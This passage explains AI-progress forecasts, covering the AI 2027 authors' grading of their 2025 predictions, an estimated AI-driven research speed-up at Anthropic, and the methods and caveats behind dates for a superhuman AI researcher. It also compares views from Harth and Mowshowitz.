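The milestones differ, so the dates aren't directly comparable, but the forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their group's own *AI 2027* scenario and found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Yet by November 2026, they thought the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Both can be true because the progress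 measure covers everything since the start of 2025, while the speed-up reflects only the current pace.

The group used several methods for its new forecast. It first estimated how much of Anthropic's speed-up came from AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", meaning skill at choosing what to try, gives a date of July or September 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Extending employees' reports of how much faster they work gives mid-2028. In the group's existing computer model, the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure had a median date of February 2027.

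That last result deserves less weight than the others. Before the METR report, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. When something that unlikely happens, the model may be wrong, and keeping only the runs that match the outcome doesn't fix it. Lifland and colleagues looked for an error but reached no strong conclusions. Adding their estimate of a 1.2-fold speed-up in May also pushes the date later. The methods aren't independent, since several start from the same heavily redacted report.

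The research-taste method also assumes an answer to part of the dispute, because it treats taste as rising steadily along with other abilities. In the model's typical surviving run, AI has the taste of a median researcher by September 2026. Harth regards such judgement as a separate ability that has fallen behind, and METR's judgement tasks give that view some support. If taste lags, AI could greatly speed up engineering and still need people to choose the experiments.

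Others changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a deliberate slowdown. Mother Jones reports that even the people most worried about AI takeover generally agree that extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

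Harth's period for testing the "single trick" view, from early 2027 to early 2028, covers much of the same time. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would refute Harth's timeline, but Harth could still be right about the design if building it had required adding a separate assessor.
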